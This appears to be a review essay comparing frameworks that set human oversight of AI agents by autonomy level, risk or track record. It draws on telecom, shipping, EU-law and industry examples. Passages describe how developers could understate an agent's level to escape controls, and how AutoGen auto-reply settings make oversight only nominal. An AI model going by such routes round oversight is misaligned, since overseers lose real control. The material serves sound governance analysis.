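Reavis (2026) heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for computer security. His *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* bases its case on cars and drones. He argues that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand what a level 2 car is, while companies that use AI agents have no shared vocabulary for them. An "agent" could be a chatbot that suggests replies for a person to review, or a system that changes live software by itself. Reavis estimates that most organisations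 deploying agents have no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy.

Reavis proposes six levels, from 0 to 5. A level 0 system only provides information. At level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 a person approves a whole plan, which the agent then carries out. A level 3 agent acts alone within set boundaries. For example, it might approve expenses of up to $1,000 and refer larger ones to a person. At level 4 people only monitor the agent and deal with exceptions. Level 5 agents could set their own goals, and he considers them unsuitable for companies today.

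Deploying an agent at a higher level would require approval from more senior people. A business owner might be enough at level 1, but level 2 might also need the security team, level 3 a formal review board, and level 4 an executive who accepts the risk in writing. Reviews would also become more frequent, from once a year at level 1 to perhaps once a week at level 4.

The comparison with cars supports a narrower claim than Reavis makes. Lawmakers could refer to SAE's levels when they wrote rules, as California did for driverless testing, but the levels did not determine what those rules should be. In the drone example, the requirements depend on the surroundings and the consequences of failure as well as on autonomy.

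Reavis accepts that the same is true of AI agents. Level 3 autonomy is much less risky for actions that are easy to undo than for payments, so he suggests setting controls for each combination of level and ability. He offers the scheme for discussion and reports no trial of it.

### ExxonMobil's Allowed Autonomy Level

Using a level to choose an agent's supervision can be circular, because on some scales the level already depends on how closely people supervise the agent. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), avoids this problem by defining an Allowed Autonomy Level as what an organisation authorises an agent to do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* likewise treats autonomy levels as controls that determine where checkpoints go in a workflow and who is accountable for decisions.

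| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Hands on | A single bounded task when someone calls on it | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2: Instructions on | Give advice and propose steps | Make the decisions and carry them out |
| A3: Eyes on | Tasks with several steps | Supervise, and approve actions that have no rollback or other safeguard |
| A4: Mind on | Whatever achieves a set goal within fixed limits, including irreversible actions | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
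| A5: Mind off | Make and carry out decisions under an authorised policy | Set the policy |

An assessor first rates what the system can do, on a separate scale from C1 to C5. This rating limits the level the system can receive. For example, a C4 system, which can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, can be rated no higher than A4. The assessor then decides whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people could undo the agent's actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, the assessor considers a lower level. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation should redesign the system before using it.

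Zheng and colleagues apply the scheme to two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that includes live readings from drilling sensors. The system is capable enough for A4 but has permission only for A3, because a badly run repair job could corrupt downstream data. A person approves its consequential actions and can reverse them.

The other system helps engineers who review around 20,000 oilfield reports a year, and can also calculate the size of equipment a well needs. It could work at A3, but ExxonMobil limits it to A2, so it only advises. Nobody can independently check its outputs against known correct answers, and a wrongly sized part cannot be corrected once it is down the well.

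The two deployments show that assessors can apply the scheme to real systems. Zheng and colleagues say the deployments also demonstrate that the scheme is effective in managing risk, but they do not compare errors or accidents at different permitted levels, so the deployments cannot show that it prevented harm. The deployments also do not show how consistently different assessors would assign the levels.

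In this scheme the risk assessment comes first, and the level records its result. The record is still useful because engineers know from it that an A2 system must have no means of changing anything, and an auditor can check whether that is true.

### TrustX ARC and the critical dimension

In Liu and colleagues' TrustX ARC, an assessor combines the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale with scores from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions of risk. These include how many people the agent could harm, how sensitive its data is and whether anyone can undo its actions.

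An agent is high-risk if it is at L5 or scores 3 on any dimension. Otherwise it is medium-risk if it scores 2 on any dimension, and low-risk if it scores 1 on all of them. L3 or L4 can also tip a borderline agent from low to medium. Each tier comes with its own controls:

- **Low risk:** documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs.
- **Medium risk:** limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring.
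- **High risk:** validation by an outside party, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, possibly with approval from the board.

Liu and colleagues call this a "critical dimension" approach, and it prevents low scores from offsetting a high one. One of their examples is a decision-support system at L1 or L2. Its scores total 17 and average 1.42, below the 1.5 threshold for medium risk. But some systems of this type use regulated data, such as medical or financial records, so Liu and colleagues give it a 3 for data sensitivity, which is enough on its own to put it in the high-risk tier.

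They work through seven typical kinds of agent in this way. In all seven, the twelve scores alone would produce the same tier, so the autonomy level doesn't change the result. The level could matter for an L5 agent with no score of 3, but both L5 examples score 3 on several dimensions. The scores are illustrative and do not come from tests of actual systems.

### A ladder for network operations

A scheme for agents that run networks and IT services specifies the controls in much more detail. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed research on such agents and proposed a ladder with four rungs. Each rung, numbered k, has a contract with five parts:

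C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

T is the set of tools the agent may use, and R is the evidence it must collect. G is the set of gates, or checks the agent cannot bypass. U covers how to introduce, undo and record changes. B sets budgets for time, cost, uncertainty and risk.

| Rung | Tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollback and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search and summarise | Sources for its statements | Rules on citation and on removing private data | A record of the evidence, with no changes to undo |
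| Analyst | Also query the network and diagnose faults | Competing explanations, checked for contradictions | Escalation to a person, with no unsupervised changes | A report that includes the explanations it rejected |
| Planner-executor | Also draft changes and make approved, safe ones | The exact change, its risk and how to undo it | Independent checks of the change against policy | Staged introduction, a rollback plan and a signed record |
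| Closed-loop controller | Read and act continuously within a narrow range | Constant monitoring and evidence of recovery | Strict limits on actions, and automatic rollback | A signed log and scheduled audits |

If a planner-executor proposed changing how traffic reaches a hospital, separate software would first check whether the change could cut the hospital off. Any engineer reviewing the proposal would receive the exact change, the completed checks, a plan for trying the change on a small part of the network, the conditions for undoing it and links to the evidence. This would give the engineer much more to judge than a chat transcript would.

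The risk budget is a limit on the estimated probability that a change breaks a policy or makes the network unsafe. Bilal and colleagues set no universal figure, because each operator would have to calibrate the limit for its own network. An auditor can use the trace of the agent's tool calls and their results to check whether the agent collected the required evidence, stayed within its budgets and passed a gate before every change.

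Bilal and colleagues describe the contract as a proposed template, and their review shows that researchers have tested little of it. By late August 2026 they had found 13 operational systems based on language models: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors. No study had tested the complete sequence of proposing a change, verifying it independently, carrying it out and undoing it, and none of the systems demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. There is therefore least evidence for these safeguards at the higher levels, where an operator would rely on them most.

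### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law also links oversight to autonomy. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that deploys it to carry out, or both.

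The system must let the people assigned to oversee it understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also help them stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so their form can vary between systems.

Article 14 only partly supports setting oversight by level. It treats autonomy as one of three factors in choosing oversight measures, alongside risk and context, but it sets no numbered levels and gives no method for measuring autonomy. A company could use a scale to explain why it chose particular measures, but no rating on any scale would prove that it had complied.

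The requirements do not apply yet because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. A mobile operator whose agents count as high-risk critical infrastructure would therefore have until December 2027.

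Technical standards might eventually make "commensurate" more precise. Providers that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. But by October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### Declaring a level too low

If a higher level requires more controls, developers have a reason to claim a lower one. The developer of an L5 agent could add an approval request that almost never appears, call the agent L4, and avoid the rule that puts every L5 agent in TrustX ARC's highest tier.

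Liu and colleagues' framework limits what the developer would gain by understating the level, because a low level cannot cancel a high score on another dimension. But the developer can understate those scores too, and even careful assessors can get them wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. They describe transaction agents as able to make purchases and payments, yet score them 1 for what they may do, a score their guide reserves for agents that only read or advise. The guide gives 3 for full authority over transactions, which would have moved these agents from medium to high risk.

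Under an Allowed Autonomy Level, declaring a low level restricts the agent. A company that declares an agent A2 has agreed that the agent will only give advice, so the company gains nothing from the low level unless the agent exceeds it. ExxonMobil's data-repair system has technical controls to prevent that. It passes the user's identity to each tool, limits how many times the agents can repeat a loop, and keeps an audit trail that nobody can alter.

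Reavis argues for technical enforcement as a general principle. He says a policy that an agent may change only development systems is meaningless if the agent also has access to live ones. Under Bilal and colleagues' proposal, the surrounding software would refuse any tool call outside the agent's level. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a separate level for each skill and does not allow an agent to promote itself. After an initial observation period, each promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, but the system demotes the agent automatically if the quality of its work falls.

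These controls work only if someone installs them honestly, so outsiders still need a way to check. Reavis lists how to verify a claimed level as an unresolved question. Feng and colleagues propose leaving this to independent bodies that issue autonomy certificates.

EU law already deals with a similar problem, because a provider can sometimes conclude that its own system is not high-risk even though it is meant for a use listed as high-risk. In such cases, the amending regulation still requires the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and to register the system in an EU database. National authorities should be able to request the assessment. A similar duty for autonomy levels would give regulators an assessment to inspect, though they would still have to decide which declarations to question.

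A level that was accurate when an organisation declared it can also become misleading. An A2 system, for example, only gives advice. If its engineers start accepting every recommendation without checking, the system is in effect making the decisions, even though it has used no forbidden tool and its log contains no violations.

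## The case for setting oversight by risk and track record

The opposing view is that oversight should depend on what an action could damage and how well the agent has handled such actions before. A single task can include actions that need very different supervision. Suppose a mobile operator asks an agent to free up space on a full server. The agent reads the logs, emails the team that owns some old files, and then deletes the files. Reading the logs changes nothing. A mistaken email is awkward and can't be unsent. Deleting the wrong files could permanently destroy billing records. If one rule covers the whole agent, the operator must either have someone approve the log reading or let the agent delete files unsupervised.

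Feng and colleagues' L4 avoids this choice, because an L4 agent asks for approval only when an action is consequential. But someone still has to decide which actions are consequential, and the definition of L4 gives no guidance on that.

### Two agents at the same level

Two hypothetical agents make changes to a mobile network without approval while an engineer watches and can stop them. One adjusts the tilt of antennas on rural masts. A bad adjustment weakens the signal for 500 customers, and the agent reverses it within 15 minutes. The other updates the central database that recognises customers' phones. A bad update cuts off two million customers for six hours.

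A bad tilt therefore causes 500 × 0.25 = 125 customer-hours of poor service, and a bad update causes 2,000,000 × 6 = 12 million customer-hours of no service. Suppose the database agent makes one bad change in 100,000 and the antenna agent makes one in 100. The average loss per change is then 120 customer-hours for the database agent and 1.25 for the antenna agent, so the database agent does almost 100 times as much harm per change even though it is far more reliable.

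A scale based only on who plans, decides and approves would put both agents at the same level, even though they differ in what they can access, how many people depend on it and how long a mistake takes to undo.

They also need very different track records. If an agent makes n changes without a failure, a common statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, provided the changes are independent and conditions stay similar. After 300 tilts without a failure, the operator could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 100 goes wrong. Showing that fewer than one database update in 100,000 goes wrong would take 300,000 updates without a failure, or about 82 years at ten a day. A good record alone could hardly justify letting the database agent act without approval. The operator would also have to limit the possible damage, for instance by updating a few thousand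 customers at a time.

### The Defense Science Board and the myths of autonomy

Objections to autonomy levels are older than today's AI agents. In 2012, a Defense Science Board task force of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy (*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*). The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them of little help in designing unmanned aircraft and other vehicles.

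The Defense Science Board's main objection to autonomy levels was that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers can divide each one differently. For example, a drone can follow its planned route by itself while a person studies the camera images and decides where to look next. The drone is then at two levels at once, and the division may change again when it lands. The Board also thought developers had misread Sheridan's levels as a roadmap, with each level a harder milestone. Sheridan meant them as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment.

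The task force argued that this roadmap drew attention to the machine and away from the people working with it. Programmes neglected the screens and tools that show operators whether a system is following the mission's priorities, then needed extra staff to fill the gaps. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one drone combat air patrol, although the task force attributed that figure to demand beyond what the drones' designers had planned for.

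They wanted designers to replace levels with a description of which functions people and computers would each perform, how this would change during a mission, and what drawbacks each choice would have elsewhere in the system. The Pentagon's autonomy researchers were still presenting this framework three years later in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015).

The criticism concerned design and purchasing, and the task force did not test whether its framework produced better systems than levels did. Its point about simultaneous functions still applies to oversight, because supervision chosen for one function may be wrong for another. 3GPP partly addresses the objection by rating each scenario and scope separately. But within radio coverage, for example, one level still covers both a slight antenna tilt and a change that leaves a hospital without signal.

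*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) took the task force's criticism further. It responds to the task force's report and quotes it at length, so it is not independent confirmation of the report's argument. The paper distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can take care of itself, and self-directed if it is free from outside control.

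A machine may have less freedom to act than its abilities justify, or more. NASA did not fully trust its early Mars rovers to act alone, because a failure would have been so costly, and had a large team of engineers manage them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, giving a machine too much freedom, is over-trust. A single scale hides both errors because it does not rate ability and freedom separately.

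They also argue that self-sufficiency depends on the situation. A thermostat manages a house well, but its designers never meant it to work outdoors in Antarctica. Likewise, an agent's track record of handling a thousand ordinary faults is little evidence of how it would act during a flood.

### Ships certified function by function

Shipping regulation has recently moved away from ranking autonomy on a single scale. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, used degrees of autonomy in an earlier review of its rules. In May 2026 it adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, as announced in *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The definitions in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) describe an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently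 of people "to a varying degree", but they don't divide that variation into numbered degrees.

The code uses "modes of operation" instead. A mode describes whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether anyone is on board. It can change during a voyage. For each mode, the shipowner has to identify who or what performs and supervises each function, and where they are.

Suppose software steers a cargo ship across the open sea while an operator on shore supervises. Near the port, a crew on board takes over the steering, but software still runs the engines. The record attached to the ship's safety certificate would list steering and engines separately for each phase of the voyage, and it has no field for an overall level.

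Safeguards depend on a risk assessment. IMO wants the number of independent layers of protection to be "proportional to the risk". These layers include safe states that the ship can enter when it can no longer operate normally. The assessment also has to account for changes in operations. If operators at a shore centre have approval to control one ship and the company gives them a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind that approval.

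IMO requires some human oversight regardless of the risk assessment. Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene in any mode. The people managing its operation must always be able and prepared to take over from the software. Some delegations had called for effective human oversight in every mode, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. One country still referred to levels when it raised the possibility of strict liability for ships with "higher levels of autonomy".

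IMO invited governments to apply the voluntary code from July 2026, so there is little experience of how well it works. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

### Authority that depends on current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) goes further and proposes a scheme that decides on each action when the agent requests it. Its starting point is that an employee who has permission to do something may still hold back because it seems wrong in the circumstances, or because a mistake could end their career. Organisations rely on this restraint when they give staff broad permissions, but they cannot assume that an agent will show it.

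Shajari describes an agent's authority as an envelope with several separate limits, one of which is how autonomously the agent may act. The others cover the actions it may take, the resources it may use, the size of its transactions, the approvals it needs, and whether it may delegate. The organisation sets a ceiling that the envelope can never exceed.

One envelope, A, is contained in another, B, if A is no more permissive than B on any limit. Shajari writes this as A ≼ B. It follows that B allows every request that A allows:

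{q : q satisfies A} ⊆ {q : q satisfies B}

Often neither of two agents has all the permissions of the other. Suppose one trading agent may make trades of up to €1,000 without approval, and another may make trades of up to €100,000 if a person approves each one. Only the first can make a €500 trade without approval, and only the second can make a €50,000 trade at all. A single scale of levels would have to rank one agent above the other or treat them as equal.

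The envelope of an agent's authority changes with the evidence. A test result or performance record supports that authority only if it is still valid and applies to current conditions. Shajari describes a trading agent that has passed an evaluation that assumed a certain level of price movement. If the market is then severely disrupted, the evaluation is still valid but no longer applies. The system could lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or restrict it to recommendations, even though the agent has not changed. Its authority could expand again once new evidence supported that.

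A high NGMN trust score earned in calm conditions could be a poor guide to how an agent will behave in a crisis. An agent's track record may also stop applying when the agent rewrites its own instructions or learns new skills, because the record then comes partly from an earlier version.

An agent's limits may also shrink while a trade it has permission to make waits in a queue. Shajari's system numbers each version of the envelope. If the trade has permission under version 41 and the current version is 42, the last checkpoint rejects the trade before it reaches the market, and the agent has to ask for permission again.

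Shajari built a trading prototype and tested it on set scenarios with a simulated broker. It reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and blocked outdated trades. These tests show that the software can apply the rules in one field, but they do not show that the rules prevent losses. An organisation would still have to decide how much evidence justifies how much authority, and the system can respond only to changes it detects.

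### The same model with different interfaces

An agent's track record also depends on the tools it acts through. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an emulated network of about 25 nodes, filled with thousands of existing settings so that a careless change could disrupt other services. The study changed only the interface and kept the language model, task and step limit the same.

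With the most basic interface, a raw shell, the agent could type any command into a device. A second interface restricted the agent to configuration commands and let it restore an earlier state. A third also blocked certain destructive commands. With the most structured interface, the agent filled in a request for a service, and separate software made the changes, checked them and reversed them if they failed.

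The table shows how often the agent completed each task. A dash means that the pilot results include no figure for that combination.

| Interface | New service | Changes to a live service | New service, with network faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 4 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Restricted commands | 7 of 20 | – | 2 of 4 |
| Restricted commands and blocklist | 11 of 20 | – | 1 of 4 |
| Structured service request | – | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

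The clearest result came from the live service, which connected 25 sites. The agent had to add two sites, move two and remove one. It always finished with structured requests but never with the raw shell, where it made about 85% of the necessary connections every time. If the two interfaces were equally good, a six-to-nil split in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. The agent also took three steps with structured requests, compared with the 40-step limit it reached with the raw shell, and used about a ninth of the tokens (the units of text a model processes). The differences between the three simpler interfaces in the first column could easily be due to chance.

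Bracciale and colleagues point out that an agent's interface and autonomy level are independent, since an agent at any level has to act through some interface. They did not vary the autonomy level or test human supervision. But an operator that knew only the agent's level in their study could not have predicted whether it would always fail or always succeed. An operator that moves an agent from structured requests to a raw shell should not assume that the agent's earlier track record still holds.

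The agent did not damage any other customer's service in any run, whichever interface it used. Bracciale and colleagues credit this partly to the agents, which gave up rather than corrupt other services, and partly to the network, which kept customers separate. An operator might therefore reduce the risk more by isolating customers than by watching the agent more closely. There was no such damage for the blocklist to prevent, but it might matter where customers share firewall rules.

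The table covers just 88 runs. Even if they were all comparable, 88 runs without damage would rule out only a damage rate above roughly 3%, and Bracciale and colleagues think a network operator would need a rate of about one in 100,000. The structured interface also differed from the others in several ways at once, including the engineering that had gone into it and its separate channel for making changes, which the simulated faults did not affect. The interface also limits agents to requests that its designers anticipated.

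### Levels as a first sort

Supporters of levels can reply that rules for every action are hard to audit. An operator with 40 agents that can each take 50 kinds of action would have 2,000 combinations to assess, and would have to revisit them whenever conditions changed. With levels, an auditor could start from a list of 40 entries, one for each agent. Even the blank form for IMO's ship record has 18 entries for how functions are performed and supervised, though it has room for only three functions, three modes and two phases of a voyage.

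Comparing agents is also harder. If two agents' envelopes each permit something the other does not, a manager may be unable to tell which agent has more authority. A regulator comparing hundreds of companies would have the same difficulty, especially if each company defined "high-risk" for itself.

Rules for individual actions can miss harm that arises from a combination of actions. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email. Each permission may be reasonable, but together they allow the agent to email the records to a stranger. Someone who reviews the agent's whole task is more likely to notice this. Shajari leaves for future work the similar problem of several agents whose permitted actions combine into something unsafe.

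New agents have no track record, but an operator still has to choose their oversight for the first day. The operator can use the agent's autonomy level to set a default until there is evidence to adjust it.

An operator could therefore use autonomy levels to decide which agents to examine first. It might start with those that act without approval, since nobody would catch their mistakes beforehand. But this order would put ExxonMobil's oilfield assistant near the end because it only gives advice, even though its mistakes can be irreversible. To catch such cases, the operator would also have to consider the worst outcome each agent's output could cause and whether anyone could undo it.

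## Whether a level can be measured consistently

If one assessor rates an agent at level 3 and another rates it at level 4, whether a duty that starts at level 4 applies depends on who did the rating. Setting oversight by track record has the same problem, because what a record shows about an agent depends on how much of the work people did. Both approaches require someone to establish which decisions the agent makes and which ones people make, in a way that lets others reach the same answer.

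### From a level to a score

3GPP's task-by-task comparison produces a whole number, so systems at the same level can still differ a good deal. To distinguish them, ETSI's *Study on evaluation of autonomous network levels* (2025) adds a numerical score that starts from the level and takes further factors into account. The score can cover a single scenario or the whole telecom system. The study gives no formula, because the right calculation depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An operator comparing suppliers and an engineer looking for weak points could reasonably score the same system differently.

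The study's indicators of effect, such as repair time, are simpler to calculate. One is the share of faults repaired on time, which rises from 70% to 90% in the study's example. For radio coverage, the indicator is the fall in the number of cells with a weak signal, divided by the original number. An operator that reduces its weak cells from 200 to 140 has improved by 30%.

Assessors should find it easier to agree on these figures than on a level, since they can take them from the operator's records. But the figures don't measure autonomy, since a 30-minute repair may or may not have waited for an engineer's approval. A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the software's effect, for example if the operator replaced its oldest equipment in the same month.

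ETSI's *Fixed Network Autonomous Network level definition and evaluation* (2025) does include a formula. It covers optical networks, including the fibre lines that bring broadband to homes, and its method has five steps:

1. Choose what to evaluate, such as setting up home broadband on a fibre network.
2. Select some typical scenarios.
3. Match the work in each scenario to a standard list of sub-tasks.
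4. Score each sub-task from 0 to 5 and combine the scores.
5. Report the level, together with the data from each step.

The assessor scores a sub-task by comparing it with written criteria for each level, and always rounds down. A sub-task that meets the criteria for level 3 and only some of those for level 4 scores 3. The score for a scenario with n sub-tasks is then a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

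Here s is each sub-task's score and w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The same calculation combines several scenarios into one overall score. ETSI offers the weighted average as an example and allows other methods. The network operator sets the weights, perhaps according to each sub-task's importance or difficulty.

### What an average can hide

ETSI divides the optimisation of access and home networks into seven sub-tasks. Suppose a system scores 4 on six of them, including finding the cause of poor quality and carrying out the remedy. It scores only 2 on the decision, which means that a person evaluates the remedies the system suggests. The operator gives the decision a weight of 0.10 and each of the others 0.15:

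(6 × 0.15 × 4) + (0.10 × 2) = 3.8

The system can't improve anything until a person has made a decision, even though it looks as if it has almost reached level 4. If the decision scored 3, the average would rise to 3.9, but a person would still evaluate each remedy with the system's help.

Another operator might consider the decision the most important part of the work and give it a weight of 0.40, leaving 0.10 for each of the others:

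(6 × 0.10 × 4) + (0.40 × 2) = 3.2

Both operators agree on every sub-task, but a rule that applied from 3.5 upwards would cover only one of them. Under 3GPP's task-by-task comparison, the system would not reach level 3, because people make all the decisions. Its profile, like many of the 243, matches no row of 3GPP's table.

Systems that need different staffing can also get the same score. With equal weights, the system above scores 3.7. So does a system that scores 4 on the decision but 2 on handling intents, where staff fill in a template to say what needs monitoring. Those staff can do this during office hours, but the system that scored 2 on the decision needs someone on duty whenever quality might drop.

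ETSI's method gives a separate score for each sub-task, so the low score is visible in the full results but not in the average of 3.8 alone. Publishing the lowest sub-task score beside the average would help, and so would a less arbitrary way of choosing weights. A separate ETSI scoring method uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people derive weights by comparing factors two at a time. This makes it easier to trace how the weights were chosen, but the choice still depends on judgement.

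Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, give each system a profile on five axes instead of a total: how it makes decisions, how it adapts, what it knows, how much control people delegate to it, and how people and other systems interact with it. In one of their examples, an assistant based on a language model that drafts network changes scores at the top for knowledge and interaction but at or near the bottom for delegated control, because it cannot put a change into effect. In their view, TM Forum's levels describe delegated control only coarsely and leave the other four axes largely unspecified. They call their own scores approximate, so a profile shows where systems differ, but another assessor might draw it differently.

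### Who assesses a telecom network

TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) sets out the operational processes to assess, the tasks within them and the criteria for judging each task. TM Forum has since produced questionnaires for particular kinds of work. According to its *GB1059G Network Planning Questionnaire v1.0.0*, each question has four possible answers, from A (most autonomous) to D (least), and answering requires subject expertise. In the *GB1059L RAN Network Optimization Questionnaire v1.0.0*, a scoring page calculates the total automatically.

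These questionnaires weight their questions. China Mobile's *GB1059C IP Network Quality Optimization Questionnaire* (2025) gives 10% to a question about whether the system accepts intents. Chunghwa Telecom's *RAN Fault Management Level Assessment* gives the same weight to a question about intents in fault management. Chunghwa Telecom answered B to that question and scored 3.7 overall. If the overall score is a weighted average, changing that answer by one level would change the score by only 0.1.

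Shared weights remove one source of disagreement, but assessors still have to choose between A and B. TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* reports that two dozen operators tried the questionnaires on fault management in 2024, and that the first results showed the questions needed refining before scores could be compared. Most of the participants then repeated the trial with revised questions.

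Operators also have reasons to score themselves generously. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, told a TM Forum event in Bangkok that if operators assessed themselves without external review, they would all reach level 4 by 2025. An IBM executive quoted in TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) said that only 6% of operators surveyed reported having level 4 networks. But an operator has more to gain from a high score in one scenario it plans to advertise than from a survey answer.

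TM Forum responded with a validation service, which it opened to all operators in 2025. An evaluator who has completed TM Forum's training carries out the assessment and submits it for validation. By the launch, 13 member companies, including IBM, had put people through the training. Validated scores can fall below level 4. For example, TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) gives the Philippine operator Globe a score of 3.23 for managing faults in its radio network.

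The Danish operator TDC NET and its supplier Ericsson received the first level 4 certification, for software that saves energy in the radio network (Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET Achieve Level 4 Autonomy Certification from TM Forum*). The certificate does not cover the rest of TDC NET's network. Australia's NBN Co later earned a level 4 validation for service assurance. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* cites that validation when it warns readers to check the scope.

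Nearly everyone involved benefits from the system. TM Forum promotes validation partly as a way for early adopters to advertise their lead. Suppliers such as Ericsson can use a certificate to sell the certified product. GSMA's *Making autonomous networks real* reports that the consultancy Capgemini helped Vodafone reach a score of 3.4 for fault and incident management and plan its route to higher levels. A consultancy that measures how far an operator is from a higher level may hope to be hired to help it get there. TM Forum writes the questionnaires, validates the results and sells training. Its *Autonomous Network Levels (ANL)* lists a bundle of three certifications at $2,125 for members and $2,835 for others.

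These interests don't show that any score is wrong, but they are a reason to want checks by people with less at stake. A few such checks exist. In one, the test laboratory EANTC ran an independent test of Huawei's equipment and management software for one type of network. It rated them 4.0 for setting up services, 3.6 for fault management and 3.8 for optimisation, according to its *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint*.

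The most direct check would be for two evaluators to score the same network without seeing each other's answers. No such study of telecom levels appears to be public. Without one, nobody can tell whether the difference between Globe's 3.23 and Vodafone's 3.4 comes from the networks or the assessors, and the second decimal place in Globe's score suggests a precision that nobody has demonstrated. The study would not be expensive, since TM Forum already has trained evaluators and the evidence operators submit.

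### Rating agents from their code

One small study has measured agreement in rating AI agents. Cihon and colleagues rated agents by reading the code around the language model, without running them. This code connects the model to its tools and determines which agent acts next and when to ask a person for input. Reading it costs less than testing an agent and avoids the risk that the agent will do damage during the test.

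Three researchers scored ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The first two attributes in the table concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight. The last column shows how well the researchers agreed.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications with the higher score | Agreement (kappa) |
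|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host computer | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Interactions between agents follow a fixed order | No limit on interactions | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
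| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If P is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa across all five attributes was 0.64, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement.

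The low figure for actions may understate how well the raters agreed. Eight of the ten applications ended up with the same score for actions, so raters would often match by chance. If the individual ratings were spread like the final ones, Pₑ would be 0.68 for actions and 0.38 for orchestration, and the raters would have matched about 78% of the time on actions and 80% on orchestration. This is a rough calculation from the published results, and with ten applications both figures are uncertain.

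Even 80% agreement on a three-step scale means that one pair of ratings in five differs. A scale with five or six levels gives raters more ways to disagree. Outside assessors might also agree less often than three researchers working on the same project.

For some attributes, the raters could look up a setting. AutoGen, for example, has one that tells an agent to consult a person always, never, or only about when to stop. Actions were harder to rate because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. For observability, the raters had to judge whether a user could understand logs written for developers.

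Settings can also be misleading. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for a person's input after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay. The person then appears to be in the loop but is closer to being on the loop. In other applications, one agent talks to the user while several others work without consulting anyone.

Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several ways of finding information is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Raters could therefore disagree even if they understood the code perfectly.

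### The levels of 30 deployed agents

Staufer and colleagues assigned levels to many more products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, using Feng and colleagues' scale from L1 to L5. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and, where possible, what they saw in the product itself, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave most products a range instead of a single level.

Chat assistants generally fell between L1 and L3, because they carry out a set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, reached L4 or L5. Perplexity's Comet, for example, gave users little chance to intervene once it had started. Agents on business platforms are at L1 or L2 during design, when people are closely involved, but once finished they often run at L3 to L5, started by an event such as an incoming email.

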